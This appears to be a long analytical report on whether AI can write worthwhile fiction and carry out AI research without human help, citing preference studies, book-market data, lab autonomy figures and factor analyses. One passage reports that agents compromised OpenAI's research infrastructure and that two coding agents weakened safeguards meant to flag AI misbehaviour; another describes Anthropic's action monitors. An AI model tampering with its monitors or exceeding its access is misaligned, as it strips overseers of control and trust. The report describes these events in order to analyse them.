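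*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) describes the same contest with the same 28 writers and a smaller group of 131 lay judges. The experts preferred the human text 82.7% of the time before the AI was fine-tuned, and the AI text 62% of the time afterward. Lay judges tended to praise text that was easier to follow, while the experts looked at narrative voice, imagery and characters' inner lives. Some of the writers lost confidence in their own taste when they learned which texts they had preferred.

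Each fine-tuned model wrote only one excerpt per author, so nobody picked out its best work. But the models did have a lot of help. Five doctoral students in English literature helped to choose sample passages and describe each author's style, and the instructions specified the content of every excerpt in detail, so the models never had to decide what a scene was about or why it belonged in a book. The definition of autonomous creative output allows only a short request, which is less help than the models had, although the human writers had the same help. The general readers also hardly agreed about quality. Their agreement was 0.12 after fine-tuning, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is complete agreement. A 70% preference among such readers means that the AI text suited many different tastes a little better, not that people loved it.

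Later evidence supports this. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a New York Times quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared passages and 54% preferred the AI versions. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) describes a study in which about 900 people tried to tell AI texts from human ones. They were right 39% of the time in one test and 52% in the other, no better than guessing. People who said they had a literary background were less accurate. The AI texts also often suited readers' tastes better and were easier to understand.

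It is unclear whether readers would still enjoy such texts if they knew the source. University of Michigan's *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* (2026) reports that people find identical writing less authentic and less enjoyable when they believe AI helped to write it. *Know Your Author* (2026) found no reliable effect of labels on how readers rated short fiction. Average ratings were 4.72 for stories labelled as human, 4.52 for those labelled as AI and 4.37 for those with no label. But the experiment had only about 250 readers, and their ratings varied so much that it could easily have missed a modest penalty for the AI label.

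A single good excerpt also can't show whether a model can write varied stories. *StoryScope* (2026) used 304 storytelling features to compare stories by humans and five AI models, all written for the same 10,272 prompts. The five models' stories were similar to one another and different from the human ones, whose storytelling choices were rarer on average. Software could still tell the two groups apart after the researchers had edited the stories for style. This suggests that better sentences alone won't make AI fiction varied. Readers may not notice the similarity in a blind test of one passage, but they probably would after reading ten novels.

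### Whole books

A novel is about 200 times as long as the excerpts in these experiments, and there is much less evidence on AI writing at that length. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon wrote in 2025 that a language model could not yet sustain coherence, quality and plot on its own over thousands of words, though they expected that to change. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) describes models that can now hold a long structure together but whose prose still feels synthetic or sounds like a helpful assistant.

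Studies of book-length AI fiction seldom have people read a whole book. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026) tests a method for tracking events across a long story, and all its scores come from an AI judge. The judge belongs to the same family as one of the models that wrote the stories, which may tilt the scores in that model's favour. *From Personas to Plot* (2026) also used models to grade stories of 20 and 100 pages. People checked a sample of the grades and mostly found the reasoning sound, but this doesn't show that the stories are worth reading. For *MultiGhostBench* (2026), a collection of AI-generated books in several languages, two people rated each book after reading five passages from it.

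These tests rely on AI judges and samples because people would need months to read a hundred novels, while an AI judge can do it overnight. But a sample can miss the faults that matter most in a long book, such as a middle that drags or an ending that the early chapters don't prepare for. The tests show that models can produce text of the right length with a fairly consistent plot, but not that a stranger would finish reading it.

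### What happened to the book market

Sales are a different kind of evidence, because buyers choose books for their own reasons. *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) examines about ten million ebooks released on Amazon from 2020 to 2025. New releases rose from about 100,000 a month before mid-2022 to more than 300,000 in late 2025. In a sample of roughly 48,000 books, a detector found almost no AI text before 2023 but found it in more than 60% of releases by 2025.

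Average quality fell. Reimers and Waldfogel use "quality" to mean whatever makes people buy a book, and they measure it mainly by the number of reader ratings, adjusted for how long the book has been on sale. Books with AI text received about 61% fewer ratings than other books in the same category and month. Much of this gap arises because new and less successful authors are more likely to use AI. But among books by the same author, those from 2023 with AI text still received about 35% fewer ratings than those without it.

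At the same time, books at some fixed ranks got better. Suppose 1,000 books come out in a month and the 200th most popular has 50 ratings. Then another 2,000 come out, of which 1,900 get no ratings and 100 get 60 each. The average number of ratings per book drops sharply, but the book that used to be 200th is now about 300th, and a more popular book has taken its place. The most popular book is still the same, because none of the new books is nearly as popular.

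The number of very good new books determines how far up the list the improvement reaches. As an illustration, Reimers and Waldfogel compare 200,000 books with a later set of a million whose average quality is half a standard deviation lower (the standard deviation is a common measure of spread). If quality follows a bell curve in both sets, about 4,550 books in the first set and 6,210 in the second are more than two standard deviations above the old average. The number more than three standard deviations above it falls from about 270 to about 233. A larger set of books with lower average quality can therefore give readers more good choices without giving them more outstanding ones.

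Amazon's figures show a similar pattern. The study found no detectable improvement in the top 200 books in each category and month, but clear gains further down, which were largest beyond rank 600. According to NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), an earlier version of the study found that the 200th-best book had improved but the top 100 had not, so the benefit begins at roughly 200th place. The study estimates that AI books raised the total benefit readers got from new releases by about 7% in 2025, which is small for a tripling of output.

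But the gap is closing. In the eight narrower categories that Reimers and Waldfogel followed most closely, a typical AI book had about a ninth as many ratings as a typical human one in 2023 and more than a fifth as many in 2025. They found the same pattern when they compared books by the same author and accounted for the author's experience with AI, so they think the technology itself improved.

*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which covered only self-published genre fiction, found AI text nearer the top of the market. The researchers ran a detector over the full text of 14,419 novels and matched them to daily sales. Books with more than 25% AI text made up 20% of all titles, 12.1% of sales and 10% of the titles in the top 5% by sales. Their share of sales grew from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by the second quarter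 of 2026. The highest-earning book among them made $643,000 from 80,431 sales.

That is far too many sales to dismiss. But a book can pass the 25% line even if a person wrote three quarters of its text, and a detector can't show whether someone planned the plot or threw away nine earlier drafts. None of the books in the sample disclosed whether they contained AI text, so their buyers may not have wanted an AI novel. The successful ones also drew heavily on earlier writers. Krass reports in *AI-Assisted Writing* that rare expressions found in existing books covered 45% of the text in the top 50 sellers with substantial AI content.

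Krass also describes two prolific publishers. Coral Hart used chatbots to write and publish 200 romance novels in a year and reportedly sold about 50,000 copies, an average of 250 per title. Bill Johns has put 445 books on sale, all written entirely by ChatGPT, and some have sold no copies. He tries to add ten a week, so he can hardly be revising them much, which probably makes his books the closest to autonomous work.

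### How much of the milestone AI has reached

AI has come close to creating worthwhile short prose on its own. Given a good brief, a model can write a page that ordinary readers tend to prefer to an expert's, without anyone picking the best of a hundred attempts. If an enjoyable page counts as a worthwhile work, it is reasonable to say that AI can already create one. But the most careful experiments gave the model its subject, so we need better evidence to say whether it can also come up with the subject itself.

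For music and film, too, the question is whether the AI or a person made the creative choices. A song's chart position doesn't show who made them, and a feature film assembled from AI-generated shots may depend on a human script and months of human editing. The video that Claude Fable 5.2 made for Ethan Mollick from a single request is a better example of autonomous work. But it is one video, judged by the person who requested it, and it doesn't show that a model could hold an audience's attention for two hours.

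The evidence does not yet show that AI can turn a short request into a long work that people seek out, without anyone selecting or editing the output. The AlphaPolis winner and the Amazon bestsellers show that readers will enjoy long books containing a great deal of AI text, but they don't show whether the model could have succeeded without the author. A publisher could test this by asking a model for fifty novels, using a one-sentence request for each, releasing every first result under a new pen name, and counting how many readers finish one and buy another under the same name.

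Writing a 450-word excerpt to a detailed brief takes little of the planning and revision that novels and research projects both require, so doing it well is weak evidence that an AI can do research.

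## How much AI research AI can now do without human help

By late 2026, AI was doing much of the everyday work of AI research, but people still chose most of the questions and decided what the results meant. The systems doing this work are agents, models that can operate a computer and carry out many steps without a new instruction for each one. At OpenAI, agents finished nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks researchers gave them.

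### The steps of a research project

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn faster if it read easy texts before hard ones. Choosing that question is the first step. Next, the researcher designs an experiment, such as training two small models on the same texts in different orders, and decides how to compare them. Someone then has to write the code, start the training runs and watch them, because a chip may fail or a model may suddenly get worse halfway through. When the runs finish, the researcher has to judge whether, for example, a 1% higher score reflects a real effect, luck or a bug. Finally, the researcher decides whether to try the idea on a larger model, change it or drop it.

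OpenAI divides its agents' work in much the same way, using six phases that Epoch AI defined: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, shows that the agents mostly wrote code in January. By August they were doing more of every kind of work, with notable growth in technical help and in watching training runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of their output.

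Measuring output by length understates planning, since a decision to drop a project may take one sentence while the code for an experiment may take thousands of lines. But OpenAI also says that its staff still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system, so the small share for planning probably does reflect the fact that people make these decisions.

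### Writing code and running experiments

AI is strongest in the middle steps. In May 2026, Clark argued that fully automated AI research was likely by the end of 2028. He relied on public evidence, including these four tests.

| Test | What the AI has to do | Early score | Latest score Clark gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench | Run the code behind a published paper and find the answers in its output | 21.5% (September 2024) | 95.5% (December 2025) |
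| MLE-Bench | Build systems for 75 machine-learning competitions | 16.9% (October 2024) | 64.4% (February 2026) |
| Anthropic's speed test | Make the training code for a small model run faster | 2.9 times faster (May 2025) | 52 times faster (April 2026) |
| PostTrainBench | Train small existing models further so that they score better | Not given | 25–28%, against 51% for experts' versions (April 2026) |

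In the speed test, a person would need four to eight hours to make the code four times faster. AI has become very good at some parts of a researcher's job. But in all four tests, someone had already chosen the goal and a way to score it. On PostTrainBench, the test closest to building a new AI system, the best agents scored only about half as much as the experts.

Clark concluded that AI could automate much of AI engineering, and perhaps all of it, although he was less sure about research.

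Some evidence from inside OpenAI fits his view of engineering. Colleagues there report that agents are very good at troubleshooting the company's research systems. Several teams used to hold regular sessions to help researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted fewer questions in one of the main internal technical support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where they asked them instead. This is good evidence that the agents' help works, since researchers would have gone back to their colleagues if it hadn't, but it doesn't show much about whether the experiments were worth running.

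### How OpenAI estimated its agents' success

OpenAI published newer figures on 18 November in its second *Research acceleration* report, subtitled *The jagged frontier* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimated rate rose from 13% to 35%. These figures count only tasks that agents finished without human intervention.

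The same report gives figures of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users, both covering 1 August to 18 October.

For the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, and grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It left out cases with an uncertain outcome, which probably favours tasks where success is easy to see, such as repairing a crashed program, over tasks such as suggesting a hypothesis. The September figures also included successes that people had helped with. In the preceding six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one intervention. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison.

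The rise from 23% to 46% could reflect both better agents and better choices about what to delegate to them, so it does not show that the agents became twice as good. Suppose agents get only two kinds of task, monitoring runs and writing serving code, and succeed at 79% of the first and 25% of the second. Their overall success rate would be about 36% if a fifth of the tasks were monitoring and 52% if half were, even though the agents were no better at either kind. OpenAI acknowledges this problem.

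The 46% figure covers only tasks that researchers chose to hand over, and they are unlikely to hand over tasks that seem hopeless. It therefore doesn't measure the share of AI research that agents can do.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task at which a model fails half the time, measuring length by how long a skilled person would need. According to Clark, that length grew from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours by spring 2026. Yet in October, agents at OpenAI failed slightly more than half of their two-to-four-hour tasks. The two measurements use different tasks and definitions of success, so the gap is only suggestive. But it is large, and one would expect it if everyday research tasks have vaguer instructions and messier code than test tasks.

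### Interns and researchers

In its September report, OpenAI said it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern" by that month. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. CEO Sam Altman set both dates in October 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026).

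An intern that fails about two thirds of tasks that take less than a day can still count as capable of several days' work, because OpenAI's definition does not say how often the intern must succeed and lets people direct the work. A system that finishes some three-day tasks with a researcher's help would qualify, so "intern" is a fairly vague capability threshold.

The 2028 goal, at least as OpenAI words it, is also less than full automation, since the automated researcher "can work under human supervision". Such a system might come very close to automated AI research if supervision only means approving a finished project. But if people also choose the questions and stop projects that go badly, they would still be doing a central part of the job.

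Figures on how much researchers use agents can make the agents seem more independent than they are. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. But an agent can run for a whole workday without making progress. When the figure was 3.1, eWeek pointed out that it measured how much work OpenAI gave its agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

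A survey of 101 people for the November report gives a better idea of how useful agents are. The median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's staff for three months of access to the best agents. Respondents clearly find agents very useful, but the other 60% of the team would still be there to direct the agents.

### Designing experiments and reading results

Epoch has tested models on some of the steps that come before and after the coding. It gives them tasks its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects, and people grade the output against the requirements an employee would have to meet. A score of 100% means Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

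Hong reported that in the November round, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. None of the six models reached the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

An average score of 82% can still leave a person with more than 18% of the work. After an earlier round in October, when the best models averaged 65%, Hong and colleagues explained that models may earn their points on the easier requirements. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could carry out. If a person had submitted the models' output, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for changes on every task. Someone still had to find and fix each mistake, which can take an expert longer than you would expect from the score.

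AI is improving at this work too. In February 2026, the Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his own job, and the AI failed every task. By October, Epoch had dropped a simple chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates chart-making in its daily work.

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 score about the same on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks, despite the 17-point gap between them on real work. The benchmarks must therefore fail to measure something that matters in office work. Hong and colleagues found that models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that require judgement or picking up a pattern from examples.

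In November's research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

These habits would also harm a novelist's work. The models reuse ideas, and *StoryScope* found similar repetition in fiction, where stories by five different models were much alike. The models also rely on first attempts, as Claude Fable 5.2 did when it made a joyless literature course for Ethan Mollick, which improved only when he pointed out its faults. A bias towards its own work may be a model's most damaging fault, because the obvious remedy for the others is to produce fifty openings or fifty research plans and choose the best. That helps only if the model can identify the best one, and can also identify when none of them is as good as an example by a person.

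Epoch's results are therefore some of the better evidence that the same weaknesses hold AI back in both fields.

AI may not overcome them in both fields at once, though, because experiments can correct a researcher's bad judgement and a novelist has no equivalent test. A model that overrates a training method it devised will waste some computing time comparing it with a rival method, but it will find out which works better. An AI with mediocre self-criticism might therefore do useful research, as long as it can run enough experiments, and still write dull novels.

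Epoch also studies AI rather than building it, so its tasks include graphic design but not training a leading model. Its test is better evidence about judgement in general than about how well an AI would run an AI developer's research.

### Choosing questions and deciding what to do next

The first and last steps of research are the least automated. According to The Rundown AI's summary, some OpenAI researchers interviewed by the company for the November report criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". When asked about a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they said people had come up with them. But they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pretraining for the later GPT-6.2 Astra.

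That is a significant change, since a model acquires much of its general ability during pretraining. How significant it is depends on what "helped" means. Codex might have proposed an idea nobody had considered, or a researcher might have picked one useful suggestion out of a hundred. As with David Cope and EMI, we can't tell from the result alone who did the choosing.

In an experiment at Anthropic, according to Clark, a researcher gave a team of agents a general direction for work on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that may become more capable than their supervisors. The agents then worked by themselves, deciding what to try next and inventing techniques that beat a baseline designed by Anthropic's staff. But a person had chosen the problem, and the agents had a score to improve. The experiment was also fairly small, and the techniques did not carry over to a model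 in commercial use.

Researchers disagree about how long people will keep their advantage. In May, despite his doubts about radical new ideas, Clark saw early signs of creativity in mathematics and computer science, and thought models might become creative enough to replace human researchers if they kept growing. One researcher OpenAI interviewed had "no confidence" that their edge in ideas would last. Others were more struck by the agents' poor judgement. Both views could be right if agents are improving quickly from a low level, but they lead to different expectations about the next year or two.

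### How closely people supervise the work

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic tried to estimate how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from work records, internal messages and other documents from July 2026 and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI took part. A separate Claude model then rated the work on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works entirely alone.

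By August, Claude was leading about 26% of the work that Anthropic measured, up from less than 1% in February. Leading meant that Claude could complete most of a task from a broad request while a person supervised. At least 90% of the work involved close collaboration with AI or a higher level of automation, but none of it had reached AL5.

Anthropic's 26% is an estimated share of all its AI research and development, with more weight given to tasks that take people longer, whereas OpenAI's 46% is an estimate of how often agents succeed at the tasks they receive. Anthropic's figure also depends partly on Claude's opinion of how much Claude does. If Claude overrates its own work, that could inflate the figure, but it would also make the zero at AL5 more convincing.

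AI already takes nearly all its individual actions with nobody watching, though people give it goals and check some of the results. In August, Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions, according to IT之家. An automatic monitor checked actions before the agents took them and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system reviewed finished work and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which only the 50 or so most serious went to human reviewers.

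Outsiders find it hard to verify how much AI research AI can now do without human help. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually good access and concluded that AI was probably already speeding up the company's progress. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help competitors. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also found that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

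Companies may also keep people involved because they do not trust the agents, even when the agents are capable enough. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service used for training, restored it with tighter restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. EconoTimes reports that two of the company's coding agents also weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI. An agent that can run a long experiment but might tamper with its monitors still needs a supervisor. A company could reasonably keep people in charge of its research for some time after AI could do it alone, whereas a publisher would have much less to fear from letting a model write a novel unsupervised.

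## Whether abilities rise together across models

Models that do well on one test usually do well on others, even when the tests look quite different. This is the best statistical reason to think that an AI that can write good fiction might also be good at research. Most of the evidence comes from technical subjects, but a large study from July 2026 found the same pattern in short creative tasks. It is less clear whether the pattern comes from one underlying ability or from companies improving many separate abilities at once.

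### How factor analysis works

Suppose five invented models take tests in storytelling, joke-writing and programming, with scores out of 100.

| Model | Year | Stories | Jokes | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2024 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| B | 2024 | 50 | 60 | 40 |
| C | 2024 | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| D | 2025 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| E | 2026 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It is 1 if they rise together in a straight line, 0 if they show no such tendency, and −1 if one falls in a straight line as the other rises. Every pair of tests in this table has a correlation of 0.7, so models that tell better stories tend to write better code, though model A comes last in storytelling and third in programming.

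Researchers can combine the three scores into one weighted sum, in which some tests can count more than others. The first component is the weighted sum that captures as much of the variation among the models as possible. Here the best weights are equal, so the component amounts to a plain average, which is 50 for A, B and C, 70 for D and 80 for E.

The first component accounts for 80% of the table's total variance, where variance is the average squared distance from the mean. If every pair among k tests has the same correlation r, the first component's share is (1 + (k − 1)r) / k, which here is (1 + 2 × 0.7) / 3 = 0.8. Three uncorrelated tests would still give a share of a third, so the percentages should be compared with a third rather than zero. Each test's correlation with the component, called its loading, is about 0.89.

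This method is called principal component analysis. Factor analysis is similar, but it is designed to leave out variation specific to each test and explain only what the tests share. When one component or factor accounts for far more of the variation in scores than the others, researchers call it a general factor.

Models can have very uneven abilities even when there is a strong general factor. Models A, B and C have the same average score, but A scores 20 points higher than B at programming and 10 points lower at both stories and jokes.

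Psychologists have studied how people's abilities relate to one another since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that scores on different mental tests were positively correlated. One component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in people's scores, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). The share is often higher for AI models.

### General ability on standard tests

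Epoch AI compared how models ranked on different benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on a mathematics test therefore predicts its rank on a programming test nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test. The categories were mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", with none specifically for creative writing.

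Because the rankings agree so well, Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each benchmark, Epoch fits a curve that gives the expected score at every level of general ability. It estimates how hard each benchmark is by comparing the results of models that took several of them. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch set it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A highly specialised model may get a low score despite being excellent in its own field, so the index would be a poor guide to a model built only to write novels.

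A single capability score also misses some differences between models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that the first component captured about half of the variance in benchmark scores. A second, much weaker component was high for models that were good at agentic tasks but poor at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. The component was only borderline distinguishable from noise, but it matched Anthropic's known interest in coding agents.

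Epoch AI considers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated, so improving that ability improves them all. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. A model that wrote excellent novels would probably be a good researcher in the deep world, but in the contingent world it might not be unless its developer had also paid for research ability. Epoch AI took Claudiness as a bit of evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on agents had not made Claude exceptional at advanced mathematics.

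Other researchers have found strong general factors in larger groups of models. Krakauer cites a study by Ilić and Gignac of 591 models on 12 benchmarks, in which one factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac preferred to call it general "achievement", because it resembled acquired knowledge more than an ability to solve new problems. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark loaded on it above 0.76.

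Haznitrama and colleagues think that so much agreement partly reflects a lack of variety in the benchmarks. They gave ten models adapted versions of three tests that psychologists use on people. The models' overall scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks, but their scores on one part, a set of picture puzzles, correlated at only 0.09. In another part, models had to find tokens hidden in boxes without reopening boxes they knew were empty. In one version of this task, GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when it saw only pictures and 0.99 when it also got the same information as text, a gap that its high general score did not show.

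### One factor for creativity

Standard benchmarks contain little creative work. *AGC-Bench* (Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) examines whether creative ability is general too. The researchers screened 3,101 papers, identified 497 creativity benchmarks and prepared 78 datasets. Their main analysis covers 67 text datasets in six domains: brainstorming, problem solving, science and technology, storytelling, figurative language and humour. They tested 83 models from 2024 to 2026 on up to 50 items from each dataset.

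The items are varied but short. In one, the model lists ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible. In another, it explains how to straighten a jammed drawer in a metal desk, choosing from objects that include pyjamas, scissors and an ice cube tray. For a science item, it reads parts of a research paper and suggests ideas for future work. For a storytelling item, it writes a scene in a photographic darkroom, told by an art student who is attracted to a classmate.

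The researchers kept each dataset's original scoring method. Most datasets use a formula, such as a comparison with reference answers, but 24 rely on AI judges. For those, two models from a pool of three scored each answer, and the researchers corrected for differences in strictness between judges. GPT-4.1 mini, for example, was much more lenient than Gemini 3 Flash.

One factor accounted for 81.5% of the variance across the six domains, with loadings between 0.87 and 0.94. By the formula above, that means an average correlation of about 0.78 between domains. Models that were good at jokes were usually also good at suggesting scientific research.

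This held under both scoring methods. The factor's share was 73.6% on the datasets scored by formula and 85.5% on those scored by AI judges. The higher figure may partly reflect the judges' preference for a certain style, regardless of the task. In a separate collection of 718 short stories, human raters gave stories by people and by GPT-4 almost the same average score, while an AI judge scored GPT-4's 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale. But such a bias cannot explain the 73.6% share on the datasets scored by formula.

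Beaty and colleagues also compared the models' overall creativity scores with their results on other tests.

| Test | What it measures | Correlation with creativity | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics index | Mathematical problem solving | 0.53 | 53 |
| Letter-string analogies | Fluid reasoning: finding rules in unfamiliar alphabets | 0.55 | 82 |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 0.62 | 57 |
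| CritPt | Research-level physics problems | 0.67 | 68 |
| Agentic index | Tasks with many steps | 0.75 | 67 |
| SciCode | Programming for scientific research | 0.76 | 75 |
| Coding index | Programming | 0.78 | 69 |

The researchers emphasise the figures for fluid reasoning and knowledge because they want to show that creativity is related to intelligence but distinct from it. After they statistically removed the variance that the letter-string test could predict, one factor still accounted for 76.8% of what remained.

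The last three rows matter more for the link between art and AI research. Creative models tended to be good at programming and at tasks with many steps, and AI research involves a lot of both. But the comparison included no test of AI research itself. SciCode is probably the closest, but it tests whether a model can write code for a scientific problem someone else has chosen. PostTrainBench, which requires an AI to train other models, would have been a better test.

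### Two meanings of creativity

In a smaller experiment, Beaty and colleagues gave 201 people and 80 models the same five tasks, such as thinking of unusual uses for a brick and writing a very short story. Software scored the answers for novelty and variety, adjusting for length, and the best person scored higher than the best model.

Models' results were more consistent across the five tasks than people's. On a standard measure of consistency, where 1 is perfect, models scored 0.64 and people 0.42, which correspond to average correlations between tasks of roughly 0.26 and 0.13. A person who writes good metaphors may be poor at inventing things, but models specialise less.

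Even so, 0.26 is far below the 0.78 correlation between domains on the main benchmark. Noise explains some of the gap, because each domain score averages many datasets, while a single task has fewer answers to average. But the two measures also rank the models' creativity differently, with a correlation of only 0.56 between the rankings. Ministral 8B, a small model, rose from 69th on the main benchmark to 3rd on the five tasks, while Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 14th to last place, 80th.

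The main benchmark largely measures whether a model can do creative tasks competently, while the five tasks put more weight on saying something unusual. A good novelist needs both. If only competence rises with coding ability, models might become excellent programmers but still write competent, predictable novels.

Eighteen models also did much better on the five tasks when the researchers told them to "be creative" than when they told them to "be effective". The improvement was about four times as large as the one ten other models got from switching on step-by-step reasoning. The researchers see this as evidence that their test measures creativity and not reasoning. It also suggests that some models score poorly because they don't aim for novelty unless asked, which would make their scores an imperfect guide to what they could write.

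An earlier study, *CreativityPrism* (2025), seems to point the other way. It tested 17 models on nine tasks in divergent thinking (producing many different ideas), creative writing and logical reasoning. According to Beaty and colleagues, scores were more closely correlated within those three domains than across them, which suggested that creative ability might not generalise.

The two results are compatible. Epoch also found higher correlations within categories than between them, but those between categories were still high. A general factor requires substantial correlations across domains, though they can be lower than those within domains. *CreativityPrism* had few models and about three tasks per domain, so its correlations were also less certain. Epoch's larger study is therefore better evidence on whether a common factor exists, and it supports one. *CreativityPrism* still suggests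 that skill at one kind of creative task best predicts skill at similar tasks.

### What a correlation of 0.6 is worth

The correlation between creativity and general knowledge is about 0.6. If both scores follow bell curves, the best guess for a model one standard deviation above average in creativity is that it is 0.6 standard deviations above average in knowledge. The knowledge scores of models with that creativity score will vary around this guess with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.6²), or 0.8.

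Such a model has about a 77% chance of being above average in knowledge, compared with 50% for a model picked at random, and about a 31% chance of being at least one standard deviation above average, compared with 16%. A forecaster who learns only that a new model writes unusually well should therefore expect it to be better than most at other things, but probably by a smaller margin.

These claims are also about how models rank against each other, and a high-ranking model may still not be good enough. The model with the highest creativity score of the 83 might write novels that aren't worth reading, and the best at coding might be unable to run a research programme.

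Correlations are even less useful for comparing the best models with one another, and those are the models that will reach either milestone first. In the invented table, each pair of tests has a correlation of 0.7 across all five models but −0.5 among the three from 2024. The positive correlation comes entirely from D and E, which are better at everything. Among real models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are similarly about level on Epoch's index but far apart on its everyday work.

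### Newer and larger models are better at everything

Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a long period tend to show higher correlations. METR's measurements of task length, for instance, run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. The newer model would score higher on almost any test, so including both makes any two benchmarks look related.

A common cause of this kind can produce most of a correlation by itself. If model size had a correlation of 0.7 with both creativity and research ability, size alone would give the two abilities a correlation of 0.49 (0.7 × 0.7). If their observed correlation were 0.6, the correlation among models of equal size would be only about 0.22 ((0.6 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49)).

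Researchers who made such adjustments found that much of the correlation survived. Krakauer studied 19 models on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, programming and science. Removing the steady improvement over time reduced the first component's share from 90% to 77% and the average correlation from 0.82 to 0.71. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, adjusted for model size instead, using 19 sets of reasoning and language problems. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

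Kearns argues that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a proxy for model size. In a standard analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tests shared. A statistical model that included size and let scores level off near the top and bottom of the scale replaced it with two main factors, which accounted for 41% and 36%. However, Kearns got nearly the same split by letting scores level off without including size. The number of abilities a study finds may therefore depend on technical choices such as whether the statistical model lets scores level off.

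*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger sample of more than 4,000 open models. It found a strong general factor that rose reliably with model size, plus smaller factors specific to each benchmark, some of which improved little with size. Models trained to follow instructions scored much higher on the instruction-following factor but lower on the factor for "soft" reasoning, and the paper suggests there may be a trade-off between the two. If so, this training could make a model better at assigned research while weakening a more flexible kind of thinking that a writer might want.

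Beaty and colleagues did not adjust their creativity factor for release date. Their models span only about two years, which limits how much release date could matter. But size correlated with creativity at 0.69 among the 42 models with published sizes, so creativity and coding are probably linked partly because larger models are better at both.

Why the two abilities rise together may not matter for a forecast of dates. If the next models are larger and better trained, and that improves both their fiction and their research, the two abilities will still rise together. The forecast fails only if developers stop improving both abilities together, and there are some signs that they have begun to specialise.

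### What fell in "the rise and fall of G"

Krakauer calls the general factor in AI models G, by analogy with Spearman's g for people. G accounted for 92% of the variance in test scores among models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 77% among those from April to September 2024. Average scores rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, but a model's result on one test became less predictive of its results on the others.

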